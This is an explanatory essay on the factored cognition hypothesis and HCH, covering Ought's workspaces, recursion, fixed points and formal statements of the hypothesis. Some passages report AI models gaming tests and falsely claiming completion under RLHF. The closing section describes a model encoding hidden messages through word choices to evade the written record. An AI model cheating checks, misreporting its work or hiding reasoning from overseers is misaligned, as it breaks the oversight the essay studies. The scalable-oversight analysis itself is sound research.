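# The Factored Cognition Hypothesis: Its Exact Statement and Its Dependence on HCH

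## The supervision problem and the idea of splitting up thought

The factored cognition hypothesis is the conjecture that many people can together solve a problem that would take one capable person months or years, even if each works for only a few minutes, sees only a small piece of the problem, and passes questions on to others who work the same way. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, made the idea its main project in 2018. AI safety researchers took an interest because Paul Christiano, then at the AI company OpenAI, had proposed iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems that relies on something like the hypothesis being true. The method is meant for tasks on which people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one.

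### Training on what people can judge

A machine learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a short program can determine who won. No program can determine whether a car was driven well, but a person can demonstrate good driving or rate the attempts. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system or guarding a large computer network, are beyond what one person can perform or understand well enough to judge. Results would show up eventually, such as economic growth over several years, but a system that learns from one such result at a time learns very slowly.

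A developer facing a task of this sort might train a model to imitate good solutions written by people, but as Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* points out, the model then gets no better than those people. Alternatively, the developer can let the model write its own solutions and reward the ones that people rate highly. This is the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. RLHF doesn't limit the model to the skill of human writers, but it rewards answers for how good they seem. This hardly matters as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Once they can't, further training makes answers more persuasive but not necessarily better. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with real benefit. But an agent that pursues it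 hard enough may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

The argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct, and reported that ordinary RLHF had made the models better at convincing them of wrong answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and easy to game, may explain much of the result. When they repaired one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. But in a post on the same work, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead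 Humans*, they accept the general argument, which they regard as clearly true in theory and already borne out in deployed products.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the supervision problem as it stood in spring 2026. Writing for the UK's AI Security Institute, they focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. They cite developers' own figures for two models from that spring. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These failures could be counted because people could detect them, which isn't possible on tasks that nobody can check.

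One remedy Bowkis and colleagues consider is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, have people make those, and use the results to make the original judgement. They think this helps so long as people judge each piece more reliably than they would judge the whole. They say it is an open question whether AI safety research can be broken up in this way. Factored cognition applies the same remedy to thinking in general, including producing answers as well as checking them.

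### Why question answering

To train a machine to think a problem through, someone must first define the task. This is easy for Go because the task is to choose a move, the data are recorded games, and the aim is to win. Deliberation has no ready-made task, data or aim. In a spring 2018 talk, published as a transcript by Ought (2018), Andreas Stuhlmüller chose question answering as the task because it covers practically every other task. Examples include "Why did the protagonist crash the car?" and "What would a good transit plan for this city look like?" Questions must be allowed to refer to material too large to fit inside them, such as a whole book.

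Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, a piece from Christiano's writings on AI control, shows how to turn a machine that only answers questions into an agent. At each decision between two actions, the agent asks the machine which action its user would think best after considering the situation at great length, and takes the likelier answer. The piece then proves, under a simplified account of how the user scores outcomes, that a rival agent can do better by the user's own considered standard only if it is also better at answering questions. If the rival scores higher, its choices must be right more often on average on the questions that come up while it is running, because the differences in accuracy over the run add up exactly to the difference in score.

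So good answers are enough for good actions, at least in theory. But no one can ever carry out the deliberation "at great length" that the question refers to, so no one can test the definition or train a machine on examples of it. Christiano took this as a reason to look for a method that trains a system on the same kind of problem it will later have to solve.

### Fifteen minutes and a hundred copies

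Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the central idea with a thought experiment about which questions you could answer in fifteen minutes with a computer. You could look things up, do some sums and weigh a few considerations. But unless you already knew the physics, you could not explain well what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken, because fifteen minutes is too short to learn it.

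Now suppose that during those fifteen minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and willing as you are and also has fifteen minutes, but the copies run so fast that you get their replies immediately. You could clearly do more than you could alone. If each copy also gets 100 copies of its own, and so on, the arrangement keeps growing. Ought asks what it could eventually do, and what it still could not.

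The labour adds up quickly. If everyone uses all 100 helpers, one step of the construction involves 101 people, including you, and at fifteen minutes each that is about 25 hours of work. A second step adds 10,000 people, bringing the total to 10,101 people and about 2,525 hours, or well over a year of full-time work for one person. A third step brings it to more than a million people and 250,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work. Yet nobody has spent more than fifteen minutes on the problem, which is too little time to learn a subject.

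Some of the conditions in Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* isolate the question of whether the thinking itself can be divided. Ought assumes that everyone is well motivated and has the same background knowledge, and that each person leaves after fifteen minutes and never comes back. No real workforce meets these conditions, but they exclude the ordinary problems of running an organisation, such as pay, shirking and differences in skill.

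The time limit has a more practical purpose. Ought wanted to train machines on records of people thinking, but a person who works on something for a month learns a lot that they never write down. If each person works briefly, and sees only the question they are given and the replies to the questions they ask, then everything that passes from one stage of the work to the next is in writing, and a model can learn from it.

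### A small example

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the question of how many US dimes it would take to fill a bathtub. The question goes to a worker, who is a person, or a model standing in for one, that handles a single question for a short, fixed time. The question comes with a budget, which is the total amount of work it may use. Here we can count the budget as ten calls to other workers.

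She does not need to know much about coins or bathtubs. She asks four subquestions, questions that she hands to other workers in order to answer her own:

- What is the volume of a dime?
- What is the volume of a typical bathtub, filled to the brim?
- When small coins are poured into a container, what fraction of the space do they fill?
- Given those three figures, how many coins fit?

The first reply gives the volume of a dime as 0.34 cubic centimetres. The first worker sets aside up to five of her ten calls for the bathtub, and the worker who gets that question asks three more people for its inside length, width and depth. Suppose they answer 140, 55 and 40 centimetres. He multiplies these to get 308,000 cubic centimetres, takes a little off because the sides slope, and replies "about 300,000". He has used four calls, counting himself, so the fifth goes back to the first worker. If the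 coins fill about 60% of the space, the metal takes up 180,000 cubic centimetres, and dividing by 0.34 gives roughly 530,000. She replies that it would take about half a million dimes.

The subquestions and their answers are her decomposition of the problem. The workers who contributed form a tree, linked by who asked whom. This tree has eight workers and has used seven of its ten calls. Its depth is three because it has three levels (the first worker, the four she asked, and the three who measured the tub). The worker who gave the tub's length did not know that the problem involved coins.

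That ignorance can lead to a wrong answer even here. If the first worker had left out "filled to the brim", the second might have given the volume up to the overflow drain, since that is what matters to someone running a bath. The final figure would then have been too low, even though nobody had made a mistake. The question therefore has to include whatever the worker needs to know. When that is too long to write out, the question can include a pointer, a short reference that the worker can open and read bit by bit or pass on unopened to someone else. Pointers let a worker with fifteen minutes take on a question about a long novel.

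The estimate was also easy because the way to split it was obvious. When it isn't, a worker can use part of the budget on a meta-question, a subquestion about how to approach the problem. The worker does this even in Ought's version of the bathtub example, asking for a few ways to tackle the task before choosing one.

### From a tree of people to a trained model

Amplification means making an agent more capable by letting it consult copies of itself or of an assistant. The person with 100 copies is one example. Another is a person who answers a question with the help of an AI model M, which Evan Hubinger writes as Amp(M) in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020).

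An amplified system is slow and needs a lot of computation, and each further level multiplies the amount. Distillation trains a fast model to give the same answers as the slow system. The model learns from questions paired with the system's final answers, so it doesn't have to follow the same steps to reach them.

Iterated amplification alternates the two, with each new model serving as the assistant in the next round. This is why Ought did not worry about the huge numbers of workers in its thought experiments. It planned to train a model to approximate what those workers would have said, not to hire them.

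Before the idea had a name, Christiano imagined in *Implementing our considered judgment* that he could spend a few days on a question with an oracle that would answer any other question exactly as he would have after the same few days with the same oracle. He doubted that the scheme would work for someone who had only seconds per question. In January 2016 he named a construction of this kind HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person can consult copies of themselves, who can do the same in turn. Ought's factored cognition project followed in 2018, with the time limit reduced to about fifteen minutes, and the paper by Christiano and colleagues appeared that October. Its experiments used hand-written code in place of the human, so they did not test whether people can split up interesting problems. Ought later ran trials with people, and by 2022 it was publishing tools for writing programs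 that divide a task among calls to a language model.

Those experiments left aside the question of which tasks can usefully be split up, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) still lists it as an open problem in the field. Ought had doubts from the start about the most ambitious form of the idea, that enough short tasks could solve any problem to any standard. This would mean that anything people now do by learning over many years could also be done without that learning, and Ought thought it reasonable to expect that this is false.

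Informally, the hypothesis is that a large enough tree of people, each working for a few minutes on a small part of a problem, can do as well as one person who thinks about the whole problem for as long as they like.

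## HCH: a person who can consult copies of themselves

HCH exactly defines the "large enough tree of people" in the informal hypothesis. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) starts with a person called Hugh and a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. The definition refers to itself, and so does the name, a recursive acronym of the kind that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested.

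### Unrolling the definition

Let R[J] be the question-answerer we get by giving Hugh access to another question-answerer, J. If J₁ is Hugh alone, then J₂ = R[J₁] is Hugh with copies who each work alone, J₃ = R[J₂] gives those copies their own copies to ask, and each further level applies R once more. HCH is a J for which J = R[J], so giving Hugh access to HCH produces the same answers that HCH already gives.

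This notation comes from *Implementing our considered judgment*, where Christiano describes an earlier oracle, a function J that takes a question and returns an answer, each a computer file of at most one gigabyte. R[J] gives the answers Christiano would reach if he could call J as often as he liked. He can also write programs, run an experiment or talk to a friend. Everything except the question and J stays fixed, as if the same few days happened over and over. When J = R[J], he says that J reflects his considered judgement, because more reflection of this kind would not change his answers. HCH keeps this structure and describes the oracle as a copy of the person.

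At least one such J always exists, provided that its answers can be random. Randomness is needed because Hugh might respond to a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and then saying the opposite. No fixed answer from the machine would then match Hugh's. But if the machine answers yes half the time, so does Hugh, and the probabilities match. The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a suitable set to itself maps at least one point to itself. There are only finitely many files of a gigabyte or less, so J is an enormous but finite table of probabilities, and R turns one such table into another. The theorem guarantees a solution, but that solution may be useless and there may be others.

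### How the recursion ends

If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same, and so will the copy's copy. In the comments on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how this could stop. If some Hugh far down the chain answers for himself, what makes him behave differently from the identical Hugh one level up? If all the others just relay his answer, using the chain is no better than asking one Hugh directly.

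Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain never ends and nobody does any work. But identical people can act differently if they get different questions. Suppose Hugh answers whatever he can and splits up whatever he can't. Asked to prove a conjecture, he sees that it would follow from three lemmas and asks about each one. The Hugh who gets the first lemma finds that he needs three simpler ones. The Hugh who gets the first of those proves it, and his proof goes back up the tree. A Hugh who is stuck can reply that he made no progress. The process ends, though it is wasteful because different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

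The recursion ends because each subquestion is smaller than the question it came from, and sizes can't keep shrinking forever. Mathematicians call such an arrangement well-founded. *Implementing our considered judgment* uses chess as an example. Asked whether White can force a win from some position, the person asks the same question about the position after each possible move. If the position is checkmate, he answers directly. Because chess positions can repeat, he has to keep the questions from looping, for instance by including the number of moves remaining in each one. He is then right about positions with no moves left, therefore right about those with one move left, and so on up to the opening position.

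A smaller question can be just as long as the original. For example, to find the result of a long computation, the person can carry out one step and ask a copy for the result of the rest. The copy's question is smaller because it has one fewer step left. If the computation never ends, the chain of questions never ends either, and the person may not be able to tell in advance.

Kennaway still objected that if Hugh asks only smaller questions, the machine gives him the answer he would have reached unaided, only faster. But speed matters a great deal to someone with a time limit. Kennaway also conceded, without needing to, that the tree reaches the answer Hugh would have reached with enough time. The factored cognition hypothesis is about whether it does.

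### When the questions go round in a circle

Suppose Hugh does sums by rearranging them. When he is asked "What is 8 − 5?", he guesses 2 and tests this by asking the machine "What is 2 + 5?" If the reply is 8, he answers 2. Otherwise he counts on his fingers and answers 3. When he is asked "What is 2 + 5?", he asks the machine "What is 8 − 5?" If the reply is 2, he concludes that 2 + 5 is 8. Otherwise he counts and answers 7.

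A machine that answers 3 and 7 matches this Hugh perfectly, and so does one that answers 2 and 8, because each wrong answer supports the other and Hugh's algebra is correct at every step. Both machines satisfy the definition of HCH, as does one that gives the wrong answer to each question with any fixed probability. Nobody would be fooled by sums this small, but with very long equations Hugh might be able to check a rearrangement but not work out either side.

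The ambiguity disappears if Hugh works out 2 + 5 as one more than 2 + 4, 2 + 4 as one more than 2 + 3, and so on down to 2 + 0. He answers 2 + 0 without the machine, so that answer doesn't depend on the machine. It determines the answer to 2 + 1, which determines the answer to 2 + 2, and so on up to 2 + 5. HCH has only one solution when the questions are well-founded, meaning that every chain of questions ends in one Hugh answers without the machine.

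Limiting the depth of the tree ends the circle but doesn't solve the problem, because the lowest Hugh has nobody to ask. If the sums are too long to count and he guesses 8 for "2 + 5", every Hugh above him builds on that guess. A bigger budget only lets the Hughs go round the circle more times before one of them makes the same guess. None of them can tell this is happening, because each sees only his own question, not the ones that led to it. Vaniver suggested that Hugh send down the whole chain of questions so far, or at least a number showing how far he and his copies have already split the problem.

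The commenter cousin_it worried about stranger solutions. There might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer to every question, or HCH might hold an irrational belief along with the belief that nobody can communicate the proof of it. Christiano had considered something like the universal answer in *Implementing our considered judgment*, where he called it a virus. He thought such an extreme outcome was unlikely because he could answer some questions directly and would have no reason to answer those with a virus. He was more concerned about circular questions, and about searches through every possible answer, which can find one that is persuasive without being right. The effects of such an answer could spread through the network even if nobody copied it exactly.

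Christiano hoped that people could check their own reasoning in enough detail to remove errors faster than new ones appeared, much as engineers get reliable results from unreliable parts. Otherwise he would keep to well-founded questions. In his reply to cousin_it, he accepted that without well-founded questions, HCH has no unique definition even once we have specified Hugh completely. He wrote that if there is a bad solution, somebody has to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method to find the right one by itself.

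Any argument that begins with what "HCH would answer" has a gap unless it gives a reason to think that Hugh's questions shrink, or a reason to expect one solution rather than another. Even well-founded questions rule out only errors whose sole support is each other. A Hugh at the bottom can still make an ordinary mistake, and the Hughs above him can still believe it.

### Person, time, channel and depth

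Rafael Harth pointed out in the same comments that HCH is a family of constructions, which he labelled by the human h and the time t that each copy has to think. Specifying h includes what the person knows and what is in the room, as well as who they are. The choice of h makes a large difference. According to *Implementing our considered judgment*, a four-year-old would play terrible chess even with this kind of oracle, while an adult would probably play perfectly.

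A third parameter is the communication channel, meaning what a message can contain and how long it can be. A runnable version also needs a limit on depth or on the total number of calls. Any finite depth gives a definite result for every Hugh, even one who always passes the question on, because the Hughs on the lowest level have to answer alone. Ought uses a budget of n calls and treats HCH as the limiting case in which n is unbounded. One of Kennaway's questions was whether the lowest Hugh knows that he is the lowest. With a budget he does, because he can see that he has no calls left.

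The time limit t is harder to apply than it looks. Harth noted that whenever a person asks a question, we have to freeze time for them until the whole subtree below has finished. Otherwise everyone in the tree would have to fit their work into the first person's fifteen minutes. Ought considered three ways of handling this with real people:

- Stop the worker's clock while she waits. She then gets extra time to think, which is what the time limit is meant to prevent.
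- Stop the clock and let a different person take over when the reply arrives. The newcomer has only what the first worker wrote down.
- Have the worker write a simple program in advance for combining the replies. This restricts the kinds of thinking she can do.

Ought preferred the second. Unwritten thoughts are lost at every handover, but workers can leave notes.

### Ought's workspace

In Ought's concrete form of HCH, every question opens a workspace, a page that one worker can see and act on. The worker can reply, edit a scratchpad, or ask a subquestion. Each subquestion opens another workspace with its own share of the budget. Only questions and replies pass between workspaces.

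Ought uses the multiplication 351 × 5,019 as an example. The worker sees the question on an otherwise empty page and asks "What is 300 × 5,019?" The software then creates a new version of her page with the subquestion added, and an otherwise blank page headed by the subquestion for someone else. The reply, 1,505,700, appears on her updated page. Whoever is now looking at that page asks for 51 × 5,019, gets 255,969, adds the two numbers and replies with 1,761,669.

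The phrase "whoever is now looking" is deliberate. Ought calls a fixed version of a page a context, and treats the worker as a memoryless map from contexts to actions, so what she does next depends only on what is on the page. A separate rule, which Ought calls the transition function, takes the context and the action and produces the new contexts. Repeating these two steps generates the whole tree. If exactly the same context comes up again, the software can reuse the earlier action without asking anyone.

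This is stricter than Christiano's definition. Hugh can keep a half-formed idea in his head until his time runs out, but a memoryless worker can't carry it from one action to the next unless she writes it on the scratchpad. Real people are also neither memoryless nor interchangeable. In its talk, Ought openly treats the claim that they are all alike as a convenient falsehood.

Plain text would severely limit what these workers could do. Ought notes that they couldn't sort a list of a million items, because nobody could send the list to the first worker. Pointers remove this limit. In the multiplication, the second worker might see only a request for the product of two numbers, with a pointer in place of each number.

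A long list is represented as its first item and a pointer to the rest. A worker can apply an instruction to the first item and pass on the rest without knowing what the list is for. Replies can also contain pointers, so a team can return an essay that no member could have written in fifteen minutes. The text behind a pointer never changes, so a worker can't edit it and unknowingly alter the work of people elsewhere in the tree. She therefore only has to return whatever would be most helpful to the person who asked.

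### Weak and strong HCH: a question about a novel

Ought's question of why the protagonist crashed the car might be about a 400-page novel. In weak HCH, each consultation is a fresh question and a plain answer, so the novel won't fit into the question. We can get around this by putting a copy of the novel on every worker's desk, which amounts to changing h.

The first worker asks ten helpers to search forty pages each for anything relevant, and they divide their pages further. One helper reports that the driver quarrelled with his brother just before the crash. The first worker wonders whether the brother had tampered with the brakes. The helper who found the quarrel might know straight away, but in weak HCH she can't go back to him. She has to explain the quarrel to a new helper and send him to the same pages.

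In strong HCH, she has kept a pointer to the first helper and asks him. She can also give the pointer to the helper reading the final chapters, where the brother tells his side of the story, so the two helpers can compare what they have read. Ought's basic workspace lies between weak and strong HCH. It lets a question include a pointer to the novel but doesn't allow follow-up questions.

Ought credits the idea of follow-up questions to Christiano's post *Strong HCH* and describes a way to make them work. When the worker starts a helper, she gets a pointer to him as he is before seeing any messages. When she sends a message, she gets a reply and a new pointer to the helper as he is after that exchange. The old pointer still leads to the helper as he was before, so she can try two different follow-up questions without either one affecting the answer to the other.

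A real person cannot return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought proposed saving the workspace and giving each new message to a different worker, who reads the saved workspace. The workspace then becomes a running record of messages and actions instead of a single question and reply.

Strong HCH makes the tree more capable, but it also weakens the claim that nobody works on the problem for long. If the first worker consults the same helper a thousand times, for fifteen minutes each time, the helper spends 250 hours on the novel. The helper is then much like a single person thinking for a long time, and the rest of the tree may have little to do. Ought's substitute avoids this because every message goes to someone new. Success by strong HCH is therefore good evidence for factored cognition only if the helper remembers nothing between consultations except what is in writing.

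Christiano came to use plain "HCH" for the strong version, while many other people use it for the weak one, so two people who disagree about what HCH could do may have different constructions in mind.

### Ten levels of ten

cousin_it found HCH hard to think about without limits on its resources, so he proposed some in the comments. Each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions of the level below, and there are ten levels. He asked Christiano what the hardest problem was that he could imagine this tree solving.

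The tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 workers, counting the person at the top as the first level. If each works for one day, the total is about three million years of work. The billion people on the lowest level, who cannot consult anyone, do nine-tenths of it.

Christiano replied that it depended on the human. He guessed that the tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

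The comment with the most votes on the post is a doubtful reply from cousin_it, who objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. He asked how Christiano had arrived at his guess and what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree, but no one in the thread answered.

Three million years of full-time work is probably far more than physicists put in during the roughly 250 years between the invention of calculus and general relativity. The difficulty is that whoever combines the results has only a day to understand them. If one of the ten replies to the person at the top relies on calculus, she has to use it without having learned it, or split that step up until calculus is no longer needed. Pointers let her pass on a long derivation without reading it, which may be why Christiano included them in his guess, but she still has to know what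 to do with it. A convincing case for his guess would need to describe how people spend those days, as cousin_it asked, however large the tree is.

### Versions that could be built

Nobody can copy Hugh perfectly, so Christiano also defined three versions that replace the copy with something that could exist:

- **HCHᴾ** uses a prediction algorithm P. When Hugh asks a question, P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
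- **max-HCHᴬ** uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which looks for the output that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ.
- **HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ** uses a prediction market. Traders bet on what a person will say after consulting the market, and the market's estimate is the reply.

HCHᴾ is easy to confuse with P's prediction of HCH itself. For HCHᴾ, P has to predict what one person will say after talking to P, which a developer can test by putting a person in a room with P. To predict HCH, P would have to guess the answer of an infinite tree that nobody has observed. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to build. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of his text, makes the same distinction for max-HCHᴬ. An algorithm that maximised the score given by HCH itself would be much more likely to choose good actions, but ordinary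 training methods don't apply because nobody can supply those scores.

*Implementing our considered judgment* had already described how to train something like HCHᴾ. The software keeps a log of questions and answers. When asked a question, it returns P's prediction of the next entry 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, the person answers a training question with P's help, and the software adds the question and his answer to the log. If P predicts perfectly, it gives the answers the person would give with P's help, so J = R[J].

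The choice of training questions matters when P is imperfect. If the software picks files at random as questions, almost all of them are gibberish, so P could be right about 99.999% of them and still wrong about every question that makes sense. Christiano's solution was to have P predict which questions the person would ask while working, and to draw the training questions from those predictions, so that P is trained on the kind of question it will have to answer. Harth thought of HCHᴾ as the limit of a series of training runs, each building on the one before, that no finite number of runs would reach.

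None of the three versions can be more capable than the predictor, learning algorithm or traders behind it. Christiano didn't know whether they would be as capable, but he thought that max-HCHᴬ probably would be and the other two probably would not. The wording on Arbital is slightly softer, describing the other two only as "much dicier". He also saw a tension between capability and safety. A Hugh who refuses to rely on replies he can't check will get less out of the machine, but he is harder to mislead.

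These versions also make the problem of multiple solutions a practical one. A predictor might settle on 2 for "8 − 5" and 8 for "2 + 5". The Hugh who rearranges sums consults it and gives those same answers, so it predicts his answers correctly every time, and training that rewards only accurate prediction will not correct the errors.

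## The hypothesis stated exactly

The definition of HCH leaves open what HCH has to achieve. A hypothesis must specify which tasks the tree can do, whom it has to match, and how much work it may use. Writers on factored cognition have specified these details differently or not at all, so there is no standard statement to quote.

### The statements on record

Near the end of his 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller gave the two questions that guided Ought's work on decomposition. The first was whether factored cognition can match a single person working over time on essentially all important tasks. The second was whether, if so, large enough trees can do better than other systematic ways of solving problems. He considered the second question equivalent to asking whether enough rounds of amplification can reach practically any level of capability.

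The answers could differ, because a tree might write as good a legal opinion as one lawyer who spends six months on it and still do worse than a whole law firm.

In notes added to the transcript, Stuhlmüller wrote that he should have defined factored cognition more precisely, as the research question of whether and how complex cognitive tasks can be split into relatively small, semantically meaningful pieces. It is not a method for aligning AI systems, that is, making them try to do what people want. If tasks can be split this way, developers still need a way to use such splitting in training, such as the rest of iterated amplification. The question also matters outside AI safety, for example to anyone building tools for delegating mental work.

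Ought had also tried to put the question almost formally. It treats the worker as a function H that takes in a text and returns a text, or "timeout" if she has not answered within fifteen minutes. An algorithm f receives a task x and a number n. It may call H up to n times and do any amount of computation between calls, and then it returns a solution f(x, n). The question is whether the following is true:

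∃f ∀x ∀g ∃n: f(x, n) is at least as good as g(x)

In words, there is one simple algorithm f that can match any rival method g on any task x, given enough calls to H.

Ought did not think this was a crisp question. A person often can't look at two solutions to a complex task and tell which is better, so nobody has a test for "at least as good". Defining the better solution as the one we would expect to prefer if we thought for longer requires an account of ideal deliberation, which is roughly what Ought was trying to produce. f and g might also contain ready-made solutions. Ought therefore asked informally whether enough short tasks can solve any problem to any standard. Elsewhere, Ought says it would like a guarantee that, for any task and any "achievable" quality, a finite amount of computation is enough.

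An older attempt, Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016), concerns policies, which are rules for turning inputs into outputs. Amplifying a policy A gives a policy A⁺. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if C is reachable from some policy B that is reachable from A. Ideally, every policy in some chosen class would be reachable from the trivial policy that does nothing. If some are not, there is an obstruction, which is a division of the policies into two groups such that amplifying a policy in the first group never gives one as good as a policy in the second.

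A newsletter for AI safety researchers later stated the hypothesis informally: any task can be performed by splitting it into smaller and smaller subtasks until a person can do the smallest ones. Rafael Harth stated a more precise version in a sequence of posts introduced by *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020). In his version, HCH with a person h, a time limit t and a communication channel ℓ can solve every question in a set Q. The sequence has a separate hypothesis for debate, a training proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. That hypothesis requires only that a checkable decomposition of the right answer exists. Because the two hypotheses differ, Harth argued that it makes no sense to speak of "the" factored cognition hypothesis.

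### A common template

Most of these statements fit the following template, which is a reconstruction and not the wording of any of these authors:

> For every task x in a class C, there is a budget n at which workers with time limit t and channel ℓ, following instructions π, do at least as well as a reference R with probability at least 1 − ε.

If we write T(π, x, n) for the tree's answer and ⪰ for "is at least as good as", the hypothesis is:

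∃π ∀x ∈ C ∃n: Pr[T(π, x, n) ⪰ R(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

The instructions π include everything the workers learn in advance and any software that routes their messages. The reference R is the standard of comparison, such as the long thinker, an imagined person with practically unlimited time.

The template allows an error rate ε because people don't always react to the same page in the same way. None of the historical versions gives a figure for it. The probability applies to each task separately, so with ε = 0.01, a tree that always succeeds on 99% of the tasks and always fails on the rest does not satisfy the template.

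| Version | Tasks C | Reference R | Workers | Fixed before the task | Budget n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, reachability | Situations that might arise in practice | Every policy in a chosen class | A person with one day and copies of a weaker policy | The amplification procedure | Any number of rounds |
| Ought, near-formal question | All tasks | Every rival method g | Fifteen minutes, text in and out | A simple algorithm f | Finite, may depend on x and g |
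| Ought, desired guarantee | Any task | Any achievable quality | Fifteen minutes, various channels | The algorithm f | Finite |
| Ought's talk, first question | Essentially all important tasks | One person working over time | About fifteen minutes, messages with pointers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ought's talk, second question | Not stated separately | Other systematic approaches | The same | Not stated | Sufficiently large |
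| Informal version | Any task | None, the task just has to be done | A person, no time limit stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Harth, HCH version | Every question in Q | The correct answer | Person h, time t, channel ℓ | h, t and ℓ | Unlimited |

The time limit can also make the claim trivial. If R is one person working for a month and each worker has a month too, a tree with one worker is enough. The claim is only interesting when t is much shorter than the time R needs.

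### Why the instructions come first

In the template, somebody has to choose the instructions before knowing the task. If there only had to be some instructions that work for each task, those instructions could contain the answer. For the question of who tampered with the brakes in the novel, they could be "Reply: the brother," and one worker would answer correctly in one call. This works for any task whose answer a worker can copy out, and the instructions can use a pointer for a longer answer. The hypothesis would then be true of almost every task, and its truth would not show whether people can divide up their thinking.

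Taken literally, the informal version of the hypothesis requires only that suitable subtasks exist for each task, so someone who already knows the solution could have picked them.

Choosing π first isn't always enough. If C is a list of 200 exam questions, fixed instructions can include all 200 answers. This is why Ought wanted f to be simple. An experimenter can get much the same protection by writing the instructions before anyone draws the test questions. Ought also allows workers to receive some training in advance, which needs the same care because a course on the 200 questions would be as bad as putting the answers in the instructions.

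The budget must be chosen after the task. If one budget had to work for every task, the claim would fail even for multiplication. A team of n people working fifteen minutes each can read only a limited number of digits. Some numbers are longer than that, and any unread digit could change the product.

In Ought's near-formal version, the budget can also depend on the rival method. Suppose the task is to give the square root of 2 to as many decimal places as possible. With any fixed budget, the tree gives a finite number of digits, and some rival can give one more. No single budget is therefore enough to match every rival, though for any given rival there may be a budget that is.

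Letting g be any method at all causes a different problem. If the task is to predict next week's lottery numbers, one possible g prints six numbers that happen to be right. This g is a valid function, but no amount of thinking will match it except by luck. The words "systematic" in Stuhlmüller's second question and "achievable" in Ought's guarantee both seem intended to exclude such methods, though neither text defines its term.

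The template also doesn't require a bigger budget to work at least as well as a smaller one. A tree might succeed with 1,000 workers, fail with 10,000, and still satisfy the template. Ought wanted mechanisms whose answers improve as people put in more work, which is a stronger condition. That condition matters in practice because whoever runs the tree must pick a budget without knowing which one is enough. As Ought points out, more calls mean more chances for one of them to go wrong.

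### Workers who only run a program

The template compares only answers, so it allows workers who don't understand what they are doing. Suppose the instructions contain a chess program, broken into tiny steps. Each worker reads one symbol, looks up in a table what to write, and passes the page on. Ought describes a similar arrangement, in which each worker carries out one step of a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. With enough workers, the tree plays chess as well as the program does, although the programmers did the thinking before the tree started.

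Ought's near-formal version is even easier to satisfy trivially. Since f can do any computation between calls, it could run the chess program itself and never call H, and again only the word "simple" rules this out.

We could limit the length of the instructions so that a good chess program doesn't fit, or require, as Stuhlmüller does, that the pieces of work be semantically meaningful. These rules exclude different cases. Suppose the workers start with short instructions, work out among themselves how to write a chess program, and then run it by hand. This respects the length limit, and it is a real success because the tree of workers devised the program as well as running it. But it breaks Stuhlmüller's rule, because each worker running the program is only changing one symbol into another.

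Which rule to use depends on what the tree is for. If we only care about capability, the second stage is harmless. But Stuhlmüller also wanted people in the tree because he hoped that any bad outcome would then have to come from a series of reasoning steps that people endorsed, and a person who endorses changing a 0 to a 1 endorses very little.

### Messages that carry more than they seem to

Workers are allowed to leave notes for each other. In the simplest scheme that Ought describes for this, they work one after another, each with the task, the number of calls remaining and the last worker's partial answer. With three calls it looks like this:

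f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker starts from nothing and passes her draft to the second worker, whose draft goes to the third. With enough workers, this is like one person who loses their memory every fifteen minutes but keeps a diary. It counts as factored cognition because the draft contains the whole state of the work, and each new worker must read it in the time available.

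The difficulty comes from state that travels outside the written record. A worker might get two pages about the same novel and remember the first while she works on the second. Ought prevents this by giving every workspace to a different person for a short time. Messages with a hidden meaning are harder to prevent. If a writer chooses between two synonyms at twenty places in a reply, the choices can encode any of 2²⁰ messages, a little over a million, and a reader who doesn't know the code sees only an ordinary paragraph.

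Well-motivated people have no reason to do this, but a model trained to stand in for them might learn to if it led to better scores. The tree's answers would still be good enough to satisfy the template, but the record would misrepresent how the tree reached them. A successful run is therefore evidence that the thinking can be split up as recorded only if it meets an extra condition, that each message works because of its explicit meaning.

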